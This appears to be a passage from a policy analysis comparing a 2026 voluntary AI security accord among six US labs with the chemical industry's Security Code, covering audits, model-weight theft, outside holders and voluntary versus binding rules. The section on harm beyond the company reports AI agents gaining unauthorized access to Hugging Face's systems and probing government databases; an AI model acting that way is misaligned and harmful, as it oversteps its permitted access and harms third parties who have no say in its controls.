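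OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the planned body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. They went ahead without it, hoping to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

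Two further commitments go beyond the accord. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to hosting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. An Illinois law requires annual audits from 2028. Unlike the accord and the pledges, the law doesn't depend on companies' willingness to take part.

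### The accord beside the Security Code

The three companies took their model from finance, where the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. The National Law Review also compared the accord with independent audits at banks and public companies. The comparison between the accord and ACC's Security Code is an inference from the documents on each.

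| | Security Code as adopted in 2002 | White House accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | ACC's members, as a condition of membership | Six companies, by their own promise |
| Who sets the standard | ACC set the routine, and each company chose its measures | Each company, with minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 |
| What the outsider checks | That the physical measures the company chose are in place | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
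| How often | Once | Not specified |
| Who picks the outsider | The company | The company |
| What becomes public | The code itself, and the share of sites that finished on time | The accord itself, with no duty to publish audit results |
| What follows a breach | Pressure from ACC and, at the extreme, expulsion | Nothing in the text |

An auditor has a harder task under the accord than a verifier had under the code. A fire chief could confirm that a plant had installed a camera without checking whether anyone watched it, but an auditor has to judge whether the controls work. However, the auditor judges only whether they work "as intended", which means as the company intended. If a company monitors its main data centre but forgets a copy of the weights elsewhere, the auditor can truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended. The hypothetical chlorine plant passed its check despite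 an open rail siding for the same reason.

FINRA differs from both arrangements. Federal law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a chemical company that ACC expelled could keep its plant and its chlorine. If the AI companies launch their authority without government oversight or compulsory membership, it will work more like ACC than like FINRA. That could still change. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards.

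None of the accord's four layers mentions the theft of model weights. They deal mainly with harm that a company's models might do to others, while the Security Code dealt with attacks on plants. In this respect the accord is closer to Responsible Care's older code on process safety, which was meant to prevent accidents. Companies can add protections for weights on their own, and the minimum standards due in January could include some. But an auditor could complete the task the accord describes without checking who can copy the model.

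### A smaller group to cover

ACC's members had only about 7 percent of the sites on EPA's register of hazardous chemicals. An AI code could cover a far larger share of companies, because few firms can afford to train the most capable models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote after the signing that the leaders of every major American lab had made the commitment. His claim is roughly right, though it depends on what counts as a major lab, since Microsoft and Amazon also develop models and did not sign.

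Small numbers also make it easier to go beyond ACC's simple check, which had to cover about 1,000 sites on a tight schedule. If each of the six AI companies kept weights at ten sites, experts would have 60 sites to examine. They could assess whether the protection was adequate, an assessment the code never required, although few outsiders may have the skill to do it.

Free riding should be a smaller problem too, because each company bears a larger share of any damage to the industry's reputation and can more easily see what the others do.

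On the other hand, a small group has more trouble punishing its members. If ACC had expelled one of its 135 members in 2006, the code would have lost less than 1 percent of its companies. The accord would lose a sixth of its signatories by expelling one, and perhaps a larger share of the most capable models. Both groups have a reason to keep a careless member and press it to improve, but a group of six has a much stronger one.

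### Who else holds weights or access

Counting companies may measure danger as poorly as production volume did for chemicals. The AI equivalent of a chemical store is any place that holds a copy of the weights or gives someone a way to reach them. EPA had a register of chemical sites, but there appears to be no public register of these places, so nobody outside the companies can work out how many the accord covers.

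Cloud providers are the most obvious outside holders, because many developers rent their computing power and a data centre has to load a model's weights to run it. Of the three large American cloud providers, Google signed the accord, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. Testing contractors may also have deep access to a model before its release, with or without its weights.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance a year of copying a model's weights from the developer and a 3 percent chance at each of two outside holders. If the three chances are independent, the risk that at least one theft succeeds is:

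1 − (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.97) = 6.9%

If better controls halve the risk at the developer alone, the total falls only to 6.4 percent. If the two outside holders halve their risks as well, it falls to 3.5 percent. Controls at the developer would reduce the total more if the developer were the weakest of the three, so someone would first have to find out which is weakest.

Developers could extend their rules through contracts, as ACC's members did with their carriers. But a developer can replace a testing contractor more easily than it can replace the cloud provider that supplies most of its computing power.

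Outside evaluators help with security, but each person with access is one more whom a thief could bribe or impersonate. ACC had a similar concern about its verifiers. An evaluator who works at the company for months could discover a forgotten copy of the weights that a visiting auditor would miss. That benefit seems worth the added risk if the company limits what the evaluator can copy.

Smaller American developers are in a similar position to SOCMA's members, who found rules for large manufacturers a poor fit. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some already object to the federal framework for testing models. ACC published its thirteen practices, so companies outside the association could at least copy them, but small developers cannot read the federal framework and so cannot follow it.

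*Incumbent Advantage*, from the opinion blog AI Central, raises the broader objection that the large companies already have the safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight that the accord describes. If Congress turned the accord into law, its signatories would have written the rules, and smaller competitors would bear most of the new costs. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also warned that companies might use safety concerns to keep competitors out. A law could meet much of the objection by applying only to companies whose models exceed a certain level of capability. CFATS similarly regulated only high-risk sites.

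Companies outside the accord may still follow another code, as chemical distributors did. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports on one group with far more members than the accord has signatories. The group's existence alone is weak evidence of good security, since most chemical associations in 2006 did not have outsiders check their members' work.

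Foreign developers such as Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China are harder for American law to cover. Every chemical plant that threatened an American town was under American law, so CFATS could cover owners who were not ACC members. Congress has much less power over a company that trains its models abroad. If a foreign developer publishes its weights, an attacker can download them, and protecting American weights would not prevent the attacker from getting a comparable model. The value of any American security code for weights, voluntary or not, therefore depends on how far its members' models are ahead of those anyone can download.

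### Harm beyond the company

In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents also probed government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system, according to AI Central. In these cases the models themselves acted on other people's computers, which is a separate problem from someone stealing the models' weights.

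The incidents show that a failure at one developer can harm organizations that have no say in its precautions. Neighbours of a chemical plant are in the same position, though ACC's members at least met some of them in community panels. The accord gives outsiders no comparable role, and the auditors report to a committee of the company's board.

People harmed by the chemical incidents could at least find out about them, whereas a theft of model weights may go unnoticed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing as it would if someone stole a tank of chlorine. A company that discovers a theft may also have reasons not to publicize it.

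This makes it difficult to measure whether any code is working. Suppose thieves copy weights ten times in five years, and companies detect and report 30 percent of the thefts, or three. If a good code then halves the number of thefts to five and doubles the detection rate to 60 percent, companies again report three. Anyone who judged the code by the reports would conclude that it had achieved nothing, although it had prevented half the thefts.

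Mock attacks, like those that nuclear power plants had to stage, would be a more direct measure. They might suit model weights better than chemicals, because testers could try to copy a dummy file without endangering neighbours, and could repeat the attempt each year at every company. If the same independent team tested all six companies, the results would be comparable, unlike those of the chemical companies' own vulnerability assessments. Neither the accord nor the December deadlines call for such tests.

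### The case for voluntary rules

Speed is the strongest argument for the accord, as it was for the Security Code, which ACC adopted about five years before the federal rules. The six AI companies signed the accord less than three months after the Hugging Face incident and gave themselves three more months to hire auditors. Illinois's audits will not begin until 2028, so the accord could bring in outside auditors at least a year earlier.

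The companies also know more about their systems than regulators do, and detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete, as the National Law Review argues. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but sees unanswered questions. The chemical case supports flexible rules, but it also shows that they can be mandatory, since CFATS was binding and still let companies choose their security measures.

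Voluntary rules can also prepare the way for binding ones, as the Security Code did at port sites. The accord's text acknowledges that governments may later turn its steps into law. Companies that already have auditors and board committees would find such a law easier to follow, but the law might be weak if Congress simply copied the accord.

ACC adopted its code while bills on chemical security were pending in Congress, and King thinks the threat of regulation is one of the pressures that make industry programmes effective. By contrast, the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal AI legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

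The government can still put some pressure on the companies. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. It could try to treat a broken public promise about audits as deception, which would give the accord a sanction that its text lacks. According to the Center for American Progress, in June the government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. But companies cannot easily predict when the government will use these powers, and neither power sets a standard for protecting weights.

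Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for stricter rules and tighter safeguards on advanced AI, and pointed to their own companies' decisions to pause testing and releases. These decisions are evidence that companies sometimes accept delays that no law requires. But the pauses did not bind other companies, and a competitor that kept working could gain from them.
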